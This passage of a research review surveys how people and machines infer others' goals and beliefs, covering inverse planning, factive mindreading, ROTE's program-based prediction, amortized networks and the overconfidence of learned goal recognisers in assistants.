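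Most of the games reused a few basic parts. Of the 126 kinds of part, the five most common made up 47.5% of all occurrences, while 63 appeared only once.

*Goal Inference using Reward-Producing Programs in a Novel Physics Environment*, a 2025 follow-up by the same group, used a simpler game in which a player launches a ball with a chosen power and angle. Participants invented 394 goals, such as landing the ball in a basket with bonus points for breaking boxes, and took at least six shots at each. The group then tested whether a computer could identify the goal behind a set of shots. The computer scored all 36,000 combinations of power and angle under each candidate goal, gave near misses some credit, and turned the scores into probabilities with a version of the Boltzmann rule. It then chose the goal that made the player's shots most probable.

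The study shows that a program can test invented goals that someone else has proposed. The method did well above chance when choosing among two to eight goals, but the true goal was always on its list, and the researchers left the task of proposing goals to future work. They also didn't compare the method's answers with people's.

Other recent work also avoids the hardest part. Siegel (2025), in *Computational Models of Goal Inference in Open-Ended Domains*, built a cooking task and found that people's predictions correlated with those of Bayesian models. *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.88 between a model's judgments and people's, but the participants only had to choose which of two final arrangements an agent was aiming for.

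Some assistants use a language model to propose their own candidate goals. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) does this for conversations, adding and dropping goals as the user talks. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) does it for a robot that helps someone cook. In 967 simulated sessions, the robot started with a vague preference such as "sweet" and watched the person's actions. It ranked the right recipe first 57.5% of the time when it generated the recipes itself, and 62.5% of the time when the researchers gave it the full list of 30.

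The list made little difference, partly because the recipes were for ordinary foods like pasta, oatmeal and smoothies. Without the list, the robot's top three guesses still included the right recipe 98% of the time, so its mistakes were mostly in ranking those guesses. Asking roughly two questions per session raised its accuracy to at least 75%. In three trials with a real robot, inference took 12 to 14 seconds per step.

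### The goal that nobody proposed

An observer who tests only a few goals can't infer one that isn't among them, however well it fits the evidence. In another Block Words scenario, the word was *chump*, but the moves made *jump* and *hump* look likely. Most people didn't think of *chump* until the last step, and the combined model with two samples had the same trouble. Exact inference tested every word from the start, so it gave *chump* a substantial probability earlier, even though the word is rare.

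Importance weighting doesn't solve this, because it only corrects the weights of goals that the model has proposed. Suppose an assistant proposes two goals after each of ten actions. A goal with a 30% chance of coming up in each proposal is almost certain to appear at least once, but one with a 1% chance has only an 18% chance of appearing. When the rare goal does appear, dividing by Q gives it a very large weight, which keeps the average right over many runs. But a user gets only one run, and if their goal is the rare one, the assistant will probably never consider it.

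Better guessing most helps people whose goals are common. In the study of invented games, 12% of all the parts used were of a kind that appeared only once. A proposer that knew every other kind of part would cover the remaining 88%, but it could still fail on as many as 63 of the 98 games, because missing one part is enough to get a game wrong. Davidson and colleagues also built a program that invents games, and found a similar limit. Raters couldn't tell its games from human ones when they were similar in type to games people had made, but found its more unusual games harder to understand and less human-like.

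The assistant may also not realize that anything is wrong. Suppose a friend boils the kettle to steam open an envelope, but the observer is considering only tea and coffee. If holding an envelope over the spout has a probability of 0.002 for someone making tea and 0.0002 for someone making coffee, and the two goals were equally likely before, the observer becomes 91% sure that she wants tea. Both goals explain her action very poorly, but rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1 hides this.

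*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) describes the same failure in robots that learn from being pushed. A person pushes a robot arm away because it is too close to her, but the robot has no way to represent distance from people, so it takes the push as evidence about something else and changes its behaviour in a way she didn't want. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) adds that keeping a full probability distribution over hypotheses doesn't prevent this, because the robot still only compares its hypotheses with each other, without checking whether any of them is right.

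Under the remedy proposed in the 2018 paper, the robot checks whether a push would be a sensible way to achieve any of the goals it knows about, and learns little from the push if it wouldn't. An observer in the kitchen could make the same check by looking at the probabilities before rescaling them. If both possible goals make an action very improbable, the observer has a reason to propose more goals or to ask. The check can raise false alarms, because a person who makes a mistake will look much like one with an unlisted goal.

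## Shortcuts that leave out beliefs or goals

Planning less and testing fewer goals both reduce the computation inverse planning needs, but the observer still explains each action by what the person believes and wants. Observers can save more effort by ignoring beliefs, because they then don't have to test every pairing of a desire with a belief. If they recognise a familiar routine, they may not need to consider desires either.

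### Ignoring what someone believes

Suppose a friend makes coffee every morning because she thinks the tea tin is empty, although her flatmate refilled it on Monday. An observer could conclude that she prefers coffee, or that she prefers tea and is wrong about the tin. Either way, the observer would expect her to make coffee tomorrow, but the first conclusion takes less thought. The predictions differ only if something changes, such as the flatmate telling her about the tin.

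Nasvytis, Gershman and Cushman (2025), in *Belief Neglect*, found that people tend to neglect an agent's beliefs when they can predict its behaviour without considering them. Participants did this by default, and became sensitive to beliefs only after training on a task that required them to infer beliefs. The researchers see this neglect as a sensible way to allocate limited effort.

In the food-truck study by Baker and colleagues, people did take account of the student's beliefs, but they had to rate those beliefs, which prompted them to think about what he believed. People also mention beliefs when they have to explain something puzzling. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), participants wrote explanations of an agent's behaviour without knowing whether its beliefs were accurate. Preferences and false beliefs both ranked higher as explanations than preferences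 that change over time.

When people explain what someone is thinking, they mention only a few of that person's beliefs. *Belief Attribution as Mental Explanation* (2025) gives the example of Sally, who has tipped out her fruit basket while looking for her keys. She presumably believes that she owns a fruit basket and that it is now upside down, but someone explaining her thinking would say that she believes her keys might be in the basket.

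Most inverse reinforcement learning is designed to leave out the person's beliefs. According to *Theory of Mind and Preference Learning*, it usually assumes that the person has a nearly correct model of the environment. The review describes an exception by Reddy and colleagues, whose method starts with observations of the person doing several tasks with known rewards. Because the rewards are known, the method can infer the person's beliefs about the environment from their behaviour, then use those beliefs to infer the reward in a new task. It needs several tasks because many beliefs could explain the behaviour in one.

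### Tracking only what someone knows

Factive mindreading is a middle option between ignoring other people's beliefs and recording them all. Suppose Alice and Bob can both see an apple on a table. Alice could store a separate copy of Bob's picture of the room, including the apple. With factive mindreading, she instead adds a tag to her own record of the apple, noting that Bob knows about it. This takes less memory, but she can only represent Bob as knowing or not knowing a fact. If he mistakes the apple for an orange, she can't record that.

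Quillien and Taylor-Davies (2026), in *Factive mindreading reflects the optimal use of limited cognitive resources*, asked when this strategy makes the best use of a limited mind. They computed the best strategy for observers of different capacities in a simple task. An item goes into one of several boxes at random, and an actor may or may not see which. The item may then move to a random box (possibly the same one) without the actor noticing. The actor goes to the box where it last saw the item, or picks one at random if it never saw the item. The observer sees everything and has to predict the actor's choice.

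The best strategy solves this problem:

maximize I(Y; Z | S) subject to I(X; Z) ≤ C

X is what the observer could notice about the actor's situation: whether the actor saw the item go in, whether the item moved later, and which box it went into first. Z is the summary the observer keeps, and C is the observer's capacity, which limits how much information about X that summary can hold. Y is the actor's choice and S is the item's true location. The observer already tracks the item for its own reasons, so S uses none of C. The best summary is therefore the one that gives the most information about Y beyond what S provides. This is an information bottleneck problem, because everything the observer uses about the actor has to fit into Z.

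The main simulations used three boxes. The actor saw the item go into a box 20% of the time, and the item moved 5% of the time. The table shows, in idealised form, how often each situation arises and what each strategy predicts.

| Situation | How often | Tracking knowledge | Tracking beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The actor never saw the item | 80% | Any box | Any box |
| The actor saw it, and it stayed put | 19% | The item's box | The item's box |
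| The actor saw it, and it moved to another box | 0.67% | Any box | The box where the actor saw it |
| The actor saw it, and it moved but ended up in the same box | 0.33% | Any box | The item's box |

Tracking the actor's knowledge and tracking its beliefs give different predictions in only 1% of cases, but tracking beliefs takes more capacity. With these probabilities, recording whether the actor knows where the item is takes 0.70 bits on average, and recording what it believes takes 1.04. In the simulations, low-capacity observers tracked knowledge. Observers with more capacity could do better with a hybrid strategy, tracking knowledge most of the time and recording a belief only when the item had moved without the actor noticing. This predicts the actor's behaviour as well as full belief tracking does, but takes only 0.80 bits. High-capacity observers came close to the hybrid strategy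 when moves were rare, and recorded beliefs throughout when moves were common.

The factive strategy did best when the item rarely moved and the actor often hadn't seen it. It also did better with more boxes, because there were more possible beliefs to record. It didn't emerge when observers had to use some of their capacity to track the item itself.

Low-capacity observers made some of the same mistakes as monkeys and apes. When the actor had a false belief, these observers gave every box nearly the same probability, and in experiments monkeys seem equally surprised wherever the actor looks. The case in the last row of the table is more informative because the actor's belief is true, but only by luck. A factive observer stops crediting the actor with knowledge when the item moves and can't resume when the item returns. Chimpanzees and rhesus macaques also fail this test, although they pass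 similar ones where the actor really knows. An observer that gathered no information about the actor did better on this test than the factive one, because it always gave the item's true location a slightly higher probability.

The model fits young children less well. Three-year-olds usually predict that a mistaken person will look where the object really is, but the simulated observers were only slightly biased toward that prediction. The model also doesn't explain why the toddlers tested by Schuwerk and colleagues showed no sign of distinguishing knowledgeable agents from ignorant ones, which a factive observer should find easy.

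Adults may use something like the hybrid strategy. Quillien and Taylor-Davies cite experiments in which people judged what someone knows at least as quickly as what someone believes. If people judged knowledge by first inferring the belief and then checking whether it was true, judging knowledge should take longer.

The actor in this model always wants the item, so the observer never has to infer a goal. The strategy doesn't obviously extend to goals, because wanting an apple isn't a fact about the apple that Alice can mark as shared. deAlwis (2025), in *Akshan deAlwis on Attribution of Desire*, raises a related objection to the view that only factive states are quick and easy to attribute. Children attribute desires that differ from their own well before they pass standard tests of false belief, and adults infer desires quickly and spontaneously. One possible reply is that young children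 attribute something simpler than a desire, such as a liking.

### Two systems, or one used sparingly

The two-systems account explains fast mindreading in another way. Low, Apperly and colleagues (2016) propose in *Cognitive Architecture of Belief Reasoning in Children and Adults* that people have an efficient system, which infants share, and a flexible one, which develops later. The efficient system is fast and largely automatic, and it records simple relations, such as where a person last encountered an object. The flexible system is slow and takes attention, but it can represent how the person thinks about the object.

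The account predicts that quick judgments will fail whenever they depend on how someone sees a thing. In one experiment, adults counted dots on a wall more slowly when a figure in the picture could see fewer dots than they could. There was no such slowdown when the figure saw a 6 as a 9. In another experiment, a robot was red on one side and blue on the other, and an onlooker who never saw it turn would have thought there were two robots. Four-year-olds and most adults correctly said where the onlooker would search, but they looked at the wrong place.

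The efficient system can do more than a factive observer. It records where someone last encountered an object, so it can predict where they will look after the object has moved. It should also predict correctly when the object has moved away and come back, but chimpanzees and macaques fail in that case, which fits factive tracking better. Infants' success on simple false-belief tests fits the two-systems account better, but this support is weakened because other laboratories have struggled to reproduce some of those results.

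Some psychologists think people have a single system for understanding beliefs, present from early in life. They argue that three-year-olds understand false beliefs but fail spoken tests because they also have to choose an answer and hold back what they know. Low and colleagues reply that children in different cultures differ in self-control without showing matching differences on standard false-belief tests.

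Other critics doubt that adults track beliefs automatically at all. In one experiment that Low and colleagues describe, an onlooker's false belief pulled people's mouse movements off course, though it was irrelevant to their task. *Evidence against implicit belief processing in a blindfold task* tested for a similar influence when the agent's false belief depended on a blindfold, and found none. The earlier effects may therefore come from how other people direct our attention, without any inference about beliefs. But the blindfold task may also have been too demanding, because participants had to recall their own experience of the blindfold and apply it to someone else.

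Adults often don't reason about other people's minds even when they could. In *Integrating specialist judgments with and without mentalizing*, participants combined advice from several people who each knew about a different part of a problem. Most used simple rules without working out what each adviser's opinion revealed. *Mentalizing and heuristics as distinct cognitive strategies in human teaching* found that some people teach by reasoning about what the learner knows, while others use less demanding rules. People switched between the two in different environments, and they reasoned about the learner more when an extra task helped them make the inference.

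### Using oneself as the model

Quillien and Taylor-Davies suggest that people save effort by assuming that others share many parts of their own picture of the world. For example, Alice probably assumes that Bob means the same thing by "apple" as she does. She may also assume that he makes decisions as she does, or likes what she likes.

People may predict what others will do by imagining themselves in the same situation and assuming that others make decisions the way they do. *A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026) calls this simulation theory, and the maze experiments leave it open as a possibility. It saves preparation because the observer doesn't need a separate model of how people act, but it doesn't necessarily save computation, since she still has to imagine pursuing each goal.

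Assuming that others share one's tastes, known as social projection, saves computation because it immediately supplies a likely goal. It also makes statistical sense. Suppose Alice moves to a town where either 80% or 20% of people prefer tea, and she gives the 80% figure a probability of 0.4. Before considering her own taste, she should give a stranger a 44% chance of preferring tea. But if she grew up among the same people and prefers tea herself, her preference is evidence that raises the probability of the 80% figure to 0.73 and the chance that the stranger prefers tea to 64%. If she already knew what a hundred other residents drink, her own preference would add almost nothing.

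Fehrler, Renerte and Wolff (2020) tested this kind of inference. Each participant had a type, drawn from one of two possible states of the world, and had to guess another participant's type. Between 50% and 70% ignored the information in their own type and relied only on the prior probabilities. In the example, such a person would guess that the stranger prefers coffee. The researchers found little sign of the opposite error, projecting more than the evidence justifies.

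People may project more in daily life than in experiments, because a type in an experiment may not feel like part of them the way a taste for tea does. Roth and Marsella (2026), in *Theory of mind on demand*, asked 40 people about the mental states of their mothers, their best friends, bus drivers and others. Some participants answered from their own past. One said that children want to steal candy and explained, "I had this goal as a child." That may be right about many children, but the method gives the wrong answer about anyone whose tastes differ from the observer's, and observers can't detect the error from their own experience.

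A machine has no tastes of its own to use as evidence about someone else's. It can use one person's preferences to guess another's, but it also has to estimate how alike the two people are.

### Following a script

People can predict some behaviour without knowing anything about the individual. A waiter, for example, will bring the menu whether or not he likes his job. In *The Institutional Stance*, Jara-Ettinger and Dunham (2025) argue that people have a separate intuitive theory for such cases, which represents groups as sets of connected roles, each with rules about what its holder does. They consider this theory as powerful as reasoning about minds, and best suited to behaviour constrained by rules.

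Roles also make new actions possible. Noyes, Keil and Dunham point out in *Institutional Actors* that a person can score a goal only because football has rules, and can marry a couple only because the institution of marriage exists. An observer who doesn't know the roles may be unable to describe what is happening, let alone predict it.

Scripts would work especially well if people act without much calculation. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) proposes that people mostly act by completing familiar patterns, guided by norms they couldn't put into words, such as how close to stand in conversation. An observer who has learned the same patterns could complete them too. *On Deflationary Accounts of Human Action Understanding* describes a similar view, that people get through restaurants, shops and traffic by associating cues with outcomes, without thinking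 about anyone's mental states. The last-movement heuristic from the maze experiments was a simple rule of this kind.

When people know little about someone beyond their role, they can assume too much. One of Roth and Marsella's participants, asked about a typical bus driver's preferences, said that the driver likes being at home because "he misses his family". The role makes this plausible, but the participant had no evidence about any driver's family. A script can't distinguish between people in the same role, and it predicts poorly once someone stops following it.

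### ROTE: explaining behaviour with short programs

*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a machine version of script reading called ROTE (Representing Others' Trajectories as Executables). It searches for a short computer program that reproduces the person's behavior, such as one that moves left until it reaches a wall, then right until it reaches another.

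1. Show a language model what the agent has seen and done, and ask for a short Python program that behaves the same way. Repeat this to get 30 programs.
2. Give each program a prior, based on how probable the language model found the text it was writing.
3. Run each program on the situations the agent has already faced. Give the action it chooses a probability of 1 − ε, and divide ε equally among the other actions, to allow for mistakes.
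4. Use Bayes' rule to turn the priors and the agent's real actions into a posterior for each program.
5. Replace programs that fit very badly with new ones.
6. Run the programs on the current situation and predict the action with the most weight behind it.

Suppose there are six possible actions and ε is 0.1. A program then gives its chosen action a probability of 0.9 and each of the others 0.02, so one wrong prediction divides its odds by 45 relative to a program that predicted correctly. Suppose also that "walk to the green block" starts out three times as probable as "patrol the walls". If "walk to the green block" gets one of the first three moves wrong and "patrol the walls" gets them all right, the probability of patrolling rises from 0.25 to 0.94.

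The calculation resembles inverse planning, but each hypothesis already specifies what to do, so the observer doesn't have to plan. The language model also writes the list of hypotheses, which the researchers would otherwise write by hand.

Jha and colleagues tested ROTE in a grid world, on ten agents that followed handwritten programs and ten people who acted out the same programs. They also tested it in a household simulator where language models controlled the agents. The table shows each method's best accuracy with any of three small language models. AutoToM uses a language model to propose beliefs and goals, then applies inverse planning.

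| What the method had to predict | Random guess | AutoToM | Language model asked directly | ROTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The next ten actions of scripted agents | 17% | 20% | 34% | 52% |
| The next ten actions of people | 17% | 16% | 18% | 33% |
| The type of action a household agent takes next | 5% | 5% | 33% | 54% |

ROTE also beat a neural network trained to copy the agents' behaviour. But the comparison with AutoToM is weak evidence about inverse planning in general. AutoToM scored exactly zero with two of the three language models, which suggests that those two models were too weak to run it properly. ROTE's figures are also the best of four versions. The people in the study were acting out scripts, so their behaviour suited a method that looks for scripts.

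The researchers then asked 25 people to watch 20 steps of an agent's behaviour and predict the next five. ROTE predicted the next action about as well as the people did, although they had first seen three other runs by the same agent and ROTE had not. ROTE did better on some repetitive scripts, such as moving in an L-shape. People did much better when the agent had a goal, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner. But they were also better at predicting a clockwise patrol, which is repetitive, so repetition explains only part of the difference.

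ROTE saves time when the observer needs many predictions. For a single prediction, it is slower than asking a language model directly, because it first has to write and test its programs. After that, it only has to run them, while the language model has to generate a new answer each time. Hypothetically, if the programs took 60 seconds to write and 0.01 seconds to run, and a direct answer took two seconds, ROTE would take less total time from the 31st prediction onward. The programs can also be reused in new settings. After watching an agent for 20 steps, ROTE predicted its behaviour in a new grid without changing the programs or their weights. It was less accurate than in the original grid, but more accurate than the other methods.

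Jha and colleagues also varied how strictly the programs had to follow a fixed set of states and transitions. They conclude that strict scripts suit routine behaviour and looser programs suit human behaviour. The evidence for this is thin, because on the human data the best-performing language model scored 31% with moderate structure and 30% with either light or strict structure, a difference well within the margin of error.

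### A correct prediction may not help

Two of the agents in the grid world show what a prediction can miss. Both patrol the edge of the grid, but one follows the wall, while the other is penalised for touching coloured blocks and leaves the wall to avoid them. When no blocks are in the way, a single program could predict both. But clearing away blocks would help only the second agent, and an observer who had only seen them patrol with no blocks in the way wouldn't know that.

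Jha and colleagues acknowledge that ROTE predicts actions and doesn't infer beliefs or goals, but they suggest that the difference may be smaller than it seems. Some philosophers regard a belief as a disposition to act in certain ways, and a program that captures how someone decides would capture those dispositions too. But the program would also have to be right about situations the person hasn't yet faced, and many programs can fit the same 20 steps yet predict different actions when something changes.

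An assistant often causes such a change. If a friend always opens the wrong cupboard before finding the tea, a script predicts this perfectly, and an assistant that follows the script might open the wrong cupboard for her. If the tea runs out, the script still predicts that she will reach for the tin. An assistant that knows she wants a hot drink can offer coffee instead.

Scripts are enough for some kinds of help. A robot can keep out of someone's way by predicting where she will walk, and Jha and colleagues suggest that a caregiver robot could use ROTE to anticipate daily routines. The robot could follow the script while its predictions are right and infer goals when they are wrong, much as Roth and Marsella propose that people reason about minds only when they need to. But it would not start inferring goals when the friend goes to the wrong cupboard, because the script predicts those trips.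 It would also have to consider her goal before doing anything that alters the routine, even if all its predictions had been right.

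## Learning to recognise goals in one step

ROTE has to write and test new programs for each agent it observes. With amortization, an observer can instead do most of the computation in advance, by training a network that later turns a person's actions into probabilities for their goals in a single step.

### Training on simulated people

Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman (2013), in *Learning Stochastic Inverses*, describe amortization as investing computation upfront so that many later questions get fast answers. For goals, the training works like this:

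1. Draw a goal from the prior.
2. Simulate someone pursuing it, using a human model such as a Boltzmann-rational planner.
3. Show the network the simulated actions, and have it give every goal a probability.
4. Adjust the network so that the true goal gets a higher probability, then start again with a new goal.

Nobody has to calculate a posterior for the network to copy, because the simulator already knows the true goal. The training minimizes

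L = −E[log q(goal | actions)]

Here q is the probability the network gives to the true goal, and E is the average over simulated episodes. The average is lowest when the network outputs the exact posterior.

The kitchen example shows why. Out of 1,000 simulated friends, 500 want tea, 400 want coffee and 100 want a hot-water bottle. All of them fill the kettle, and then 400 of those who want tea, 40 of those who want coffee and 10 of those who want a hot-water bottle reach for the tea tin. The network receives the same input in all 450 cases, so it has to give the same output. If it outputs the true proportions (0.89, 0.09 and 0.02), its average loss is 0.40. If it gives tea 99% and splits the rest evenly, the average loss rises to 0.60, because the loss is much higher for the 50 friends who don't want tea.

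The goal predictor inside AssistanceZero learns in much this way. But training builds the prior, the human model and the kinds of kitchen into the network. According to *The molecular memory code and synaptic plasticity* (2022), amortization can greatly reduce the computation needed for inference but makes it less flexible. If the friend gives up coffee, an inverse planner only needs a new prior, but the network will keep suggesting coffee until someone retrains it or corrects its answers.

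### When the training pays for itself

The number of inferences needed to recover the cost of training is

break-even number = training cost / (cost of slow inference − cost of fast inference)

In an earlier example, an observer with 50 possible goals needed 2,000 seconds of planning to interpret 20 actions. Suppose training a network takes 100,000 simulated episodes. Each episode requires only one two-second plan because the simulated person has only one goal, so the simulations take 200,000 seconds. Adjusting the network takes another 72,000 seconds (20 hours), for a total of 272,000. If the trained network then infers goals almost instantly, the time it saves equals the time spent training it after 136 episodes.

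Amortization saves less computation when the alternative is already fast. The model that proposed and tested words in Block Words took 0.44 seconds per action. A network that took 72,000 seconds to train would have to interpret about 164,000 actions before it saved any computation. The network might still be worth training for an assistant that has to respond at once, because the training happens before the user arrives.

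*Inverse Decision-Making Using Neural Amortized Bayesian Actors* (Straub, Niehues and colleagues, 2025) reports computing times for a method that amortizes the person's decision rather than the observer's inference. A network learned what someone with given beliefs and a given cost function would do in simple perception and movement tasks, and an ordinary sampling method then inferred both from behaviour. Training took 10 minutes, and each set of 60 trials then took 10 seconds to analyse. If an older method needed an hour per set, the network would save time on the first set, even including training.

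Changing the human model usually means training a new network. *Meta-Amortized Cognitive Modeling* (Huang, Schumacher and colleagues, 2026) reports that training and validating each one often takes hours to days. Huang and colleagues therefore trained a single network to cover 14.6 billion versions of three families of human decision-making models, which took about a day on one graphics processor. They estimate that separate networks would take the equivalent of 2.5 hours each to train, so the shared network saves time after about ten versions.

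The shared network is slightly less accurate, a loss researchers call the amortization gap. For one family of models, its median error was 0.054, compared with 0.046 for networks that each learned a single version. The gap was larger for a family left out of the original training. Even after extra training on that family, the shared network's error was 0.134, compared with 0.076. These models explain people's choices and response times, not their goals, but a goal recogniser faces the same trade-off if it must handle many kinds of people.

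### Do people reuse their inferences?

In *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, Gershman and Goodman (2014) told 146 people that an enemy was bribing a group of military officers. An officer would defect with probability 0.7 if his superior had defected and 0.3 if not. One question was whether a middle-ranking officer had defected, given what his two juniors had done. Answering it was a useful step towards answering a harder question about the general.

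Among the half of participants who saw the easier question first, answers to it correlated with answers to the harder one (0.28). Everyone had the same evidence, so this correlation comes from individual differences that people carried over from one answer to the next. Among those who saw the harder question first, there was no reliable correlation (−0.11). In a second experiment, with 103 people in the analysis, seeing the easier question first also made people faster at the harder one, relative to a similar question they couldn't prepare for.

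A correlation of 0.28 accounts for only about 8% of the variation in answers, and remembering one answer for a few minutes is much less than learning a general shortcut. A 2020 study by Dasgupta and colleagues, described in *The molecular memory code and synaptic plasticity*, comes closer to showing that people learn such shortcuts. Some people practised on problems in which the evidence was very informative and the prior probabilities were not. They learned to ignore the priors, and kept ignoring them in test problems where the priors mattered. People who practised on problems with informative priors and uninformative evidence learned to ignore the evidence instead. A network of limited capacity would do the same, because it fits the problems that are most common in its training.

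Neither study involved mindreading, but a similar experiment could test it. One group would watch walkers whose routes reveal where they are going, while another would watch walkers who nearly all go to the same café. Both groups would then learn how popular each destination is in a new town and watch the same ambiguous walk there. If people use inverse planning, both groups should make the same inference. If they have learned a shortcut, the first group should rely more on the route and the second more on the destinations' popularity.

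Response times could provide a second test. Children who add by counting take longer as the smaller of the two numbers increases, but by the age of ten they remember some sums and the difference shrinks. Similarly, practised observers might take no longer when there are more possible goals, except in an unfamiliar setting. The maze experiments are already evidence against the simplest shortcut, a memorised link between a path and a goal, because people interpreted the same path differently when the wall had a gap in it. But a network that also took the positions of the walls as input could make the same distinction.

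### A network and a planner compared with the brain

Malik, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Bottom-up and generative computations uniquely explain neural responses across the social brain*, looked for both kinds of computation in brain activity. They scanned 29 people and analysed data from 25. In the scanner, participants watched 50 ten-second videos of two animated shapes that pushed objects and helped or obstructed each other. Their task was to pay attention to whether the shapes' relationship was friendly, neutral or adversarial.

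The researchers compared two models. SocialGNN is a graph network that classifies the relationship between the shapes without representing goals or beliefs. It uses visual information, such as where the shapes are, how fast they are moving and whether they are touching. SIMPLE is an inverse planner that infers the shapes' goals and relationship together. To compare a model with a brain region, the researchers measured how much each pair of videos differed in the model's output and in the region's response. The model matches the region if the same pairs differ most in both.

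The posterior superior temporal sulcus responds when people watch social interactions, and the temporoparietal junction responds when people think about others' mental states. In the right half of the brain, SocialGNN and SIMPLE each explained some variation in both regions that the other didn't. The expected result was that SocialGNN would match the first region and SIMPLE the second. A network similar to SocialGNN but without the graph structure matched neither region.

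The researchers also split each video into five two-second windows. SocialGNN's match with brain activity peaked in the early to middle part of the video and then declined, while SIMPLE's grew steadily. This timing analysis was exploratory; they hadn't planned it in advance. The difference between the two patterns was statistically significant in the first region (p < 0.001) but not in the second (p = 0.062).

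One explanation is that people recognise a relationship quickly and then reason about the goals behind it. But SIMPLE's output came from the whole video, so it might match later brain activity only because viewers had by then seen enough to reach the same conclusion. The study was also about relationships, not goals, and the researchers chose videos on which the two models tended to disagree. The study supports the idea that the brain does more than one kind of computation here, but it doesn't show that people have a learned shortcut for inferring goals.

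### From one network to a network for each goal

The best-known early recogniser is ToMnet, which Neil Rabinowitz and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in 2018. It took a simulated agent's past behaviour as input, summarised what kind of agent it was, and predicted what the agent would do next without using a planner. Later researchers have used ToMnet as a baseline.

Some newer systems learn a separate policy for each goal instead. Each policy gives the likelihood in Bayes' rule for its goal, so the observer no longer has to plan and can add a goal by training one more policy. *Goal Recognition using Actor-Critic Optimization* (Nageris, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2025) describes a system that trains these policies by reinforcement learning. In tasks with continuous movement, the system was more accurate than earlier methods and needed much less computation and memory.

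Learning policies from reward still means assuming that people act efficiently. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) learns policies from demonstrations instead. Its example is a woman who can reach the grocery by going north or east first, and always goes north because she likes the park. If she sets off east one morning, she is probably going to work. An observer who considers only distance can't tell, because east is also an efficient way to the grocery.

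In a small grid world where agents had habits like this, GRAIL recognised goals almost perfectly, while a system trained on reward scored 0.3 to 0.5 out of 1 on an accuracy measure. When agents behaved optimally, GRAIL was about as good as the reward-trained systems or slightly worse. The demonstrations came from scripts and trained programs, not people, and there were at most six goals. A household robot that had to recognise 50 goals would need demonstrations of each one.

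### Where learned recognisers go wrong

A recogniser can learn patterns that reflect how its training data was made rather than the goals themselves. In *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation*, Abdelwahed, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2026) point out that standard datasets come from similar planning programs and so leave out many equally good ways to reach a goal. They generated five plans for each goal and tested a well-known recogniser that isn't a neural network. In one task, it identified the right tower of blocks from only one of the five plans.

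With half of each plan's actions visible, the recogniser scored 90% across all the tasks when it had to recognise at least one of the five plans, and 54% when it had to recognise all five. Part of that drop comes from the stricter standard. A recogniser that made mistakes at random on 12% of plans, regardless of which planner produced them, would get all five right only 53% of the time.

Networks can also learn shortcut cues, which predict the answer in training but are unrelated to what the person wants. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) lists this among the main obstacles to learned theory of mind. The video transformer that predicted the key would be beside the agent had learned such a cue from its training videos. More videos of the same kind wouldn't have helped, because the cue would have worked in those too.

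Overconfidence is the most dangerous failure for an assistant, because it may act on a wrong answer instead of asking. *WoRD* (Anschel and Keren, 2026) studied overconfidence using recordings of cars at roundabouts. Cars heading for different exits follow the same curve at first, so a good observer should stay unsure which exit a car will take until it begins to turn off.

One study compared a classifier, which maps the movement so far directly to an exit, with WoRD, which checks each exit separately. For each exit, WoRD uses a network to generate realistic routes there that fit the movement so far, then compares the exits using Bayes' rule. In the easiest simulated task, the classifier's top guess was right more often (88.4%, compared with 84.6% for WoRD). At roundabouts neither method had seen in training, WoRD did better (71.3%, compared with 63.4%).

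Anschel and Keren also report that the classifier gave a wrong exit a probability of at least 92% at 48.4% of moments, compared with 14.1% for WoRD. These figures can't be right as stated, because the classifier's top guess was correct 63.4% of the time, which leaves at most 36.6% for confident errors. WoRD still scored better on a standard measure of how accurate probabilities are (0.22 compared with 0.32, where lower is better). This suggests that its probabilities were more reliable, but how much less overconfident it was is unclear.

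The researchers blame the classifier's training objective, described above. That objective penalised false certainty in the kitchen example because the simulation supplied many people who did the same thing for different reasons. But a limited set of recordings may include only one car that took a particular path, and a network can lower its loss by memorising where that car went. It then becomes too certain about new cars.

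### Letting a planner check the network

A network that is often wrong can still be useful if it only suggests goals for slower inverse planning to test, with the same weighting as in Block Words.

In *Neural Amortized Inference for Nested Multi-agent Reasoning*, Jha, Le and colleagues (2023) tested this on problems where one agent has to reason about another. In their first task, Alice wants to put two particular blocks together, and Bob wants to either help or hinder her. Neither knows the other's goal. To work out what Bob wants, an observer has to consider what Bob thinks Alice wants. With ten blocks there are 45 possible pairs, so Alice's and Bob's goals can combine in 90 ways.

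The network proposed goals for Alice, and the planner tested them. The system considered only six of the 90 combinations but was about as accurate as exact inference over all of them. The network's guesses about Alice's goal were right only about 17% of the time, compared with about 2% for random guesses. If each proposal has a 17% chance of being right, ten proposals will include the right goal 84% of the time, compared with 20% for ten random ones. A version that proposed goals at random was much less accurate, and so was ToMnet, which tried to identify Bob's goal directly.

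In the second task, the combined system predicted what drivers would do at a junction where they couldn't see every car. It needed nine of 72 hypotheses to come close to exact inference. ToMnet never correctly predicted that one driver would honk to warn another, which depends on what the first driver thinks the other has noticed. The combined system still did better when Jha and colleagues added a fourth car or an inattentive driver, neither of which had appeared in training.

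The reported savings are in hypotheses, not seconds, and exclude the computation used for training. Some of the training behaviour was also generated with exact inference, so it isn't clear how many uses it would take to save more computation than training used. In the kitchen example, checking five of the 50 goals would take 200 seconds instead of 2,000. The time saved would make up for the training time after about 151 episodes instead of 136, but 200 seconds is still too slow for live help unless the observer also plans only a few steps ahead.

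The planner still can't test a goal that the network never proposes. If there are 50 goals and one proposal in ten is picked at random, such a goal has only a 2% chance of being considered in each round. Checking only when the network's confidence is low would save time, but it would miss an overconfident network's mistakes. It would be safer to check before any action that would be hard to undo.

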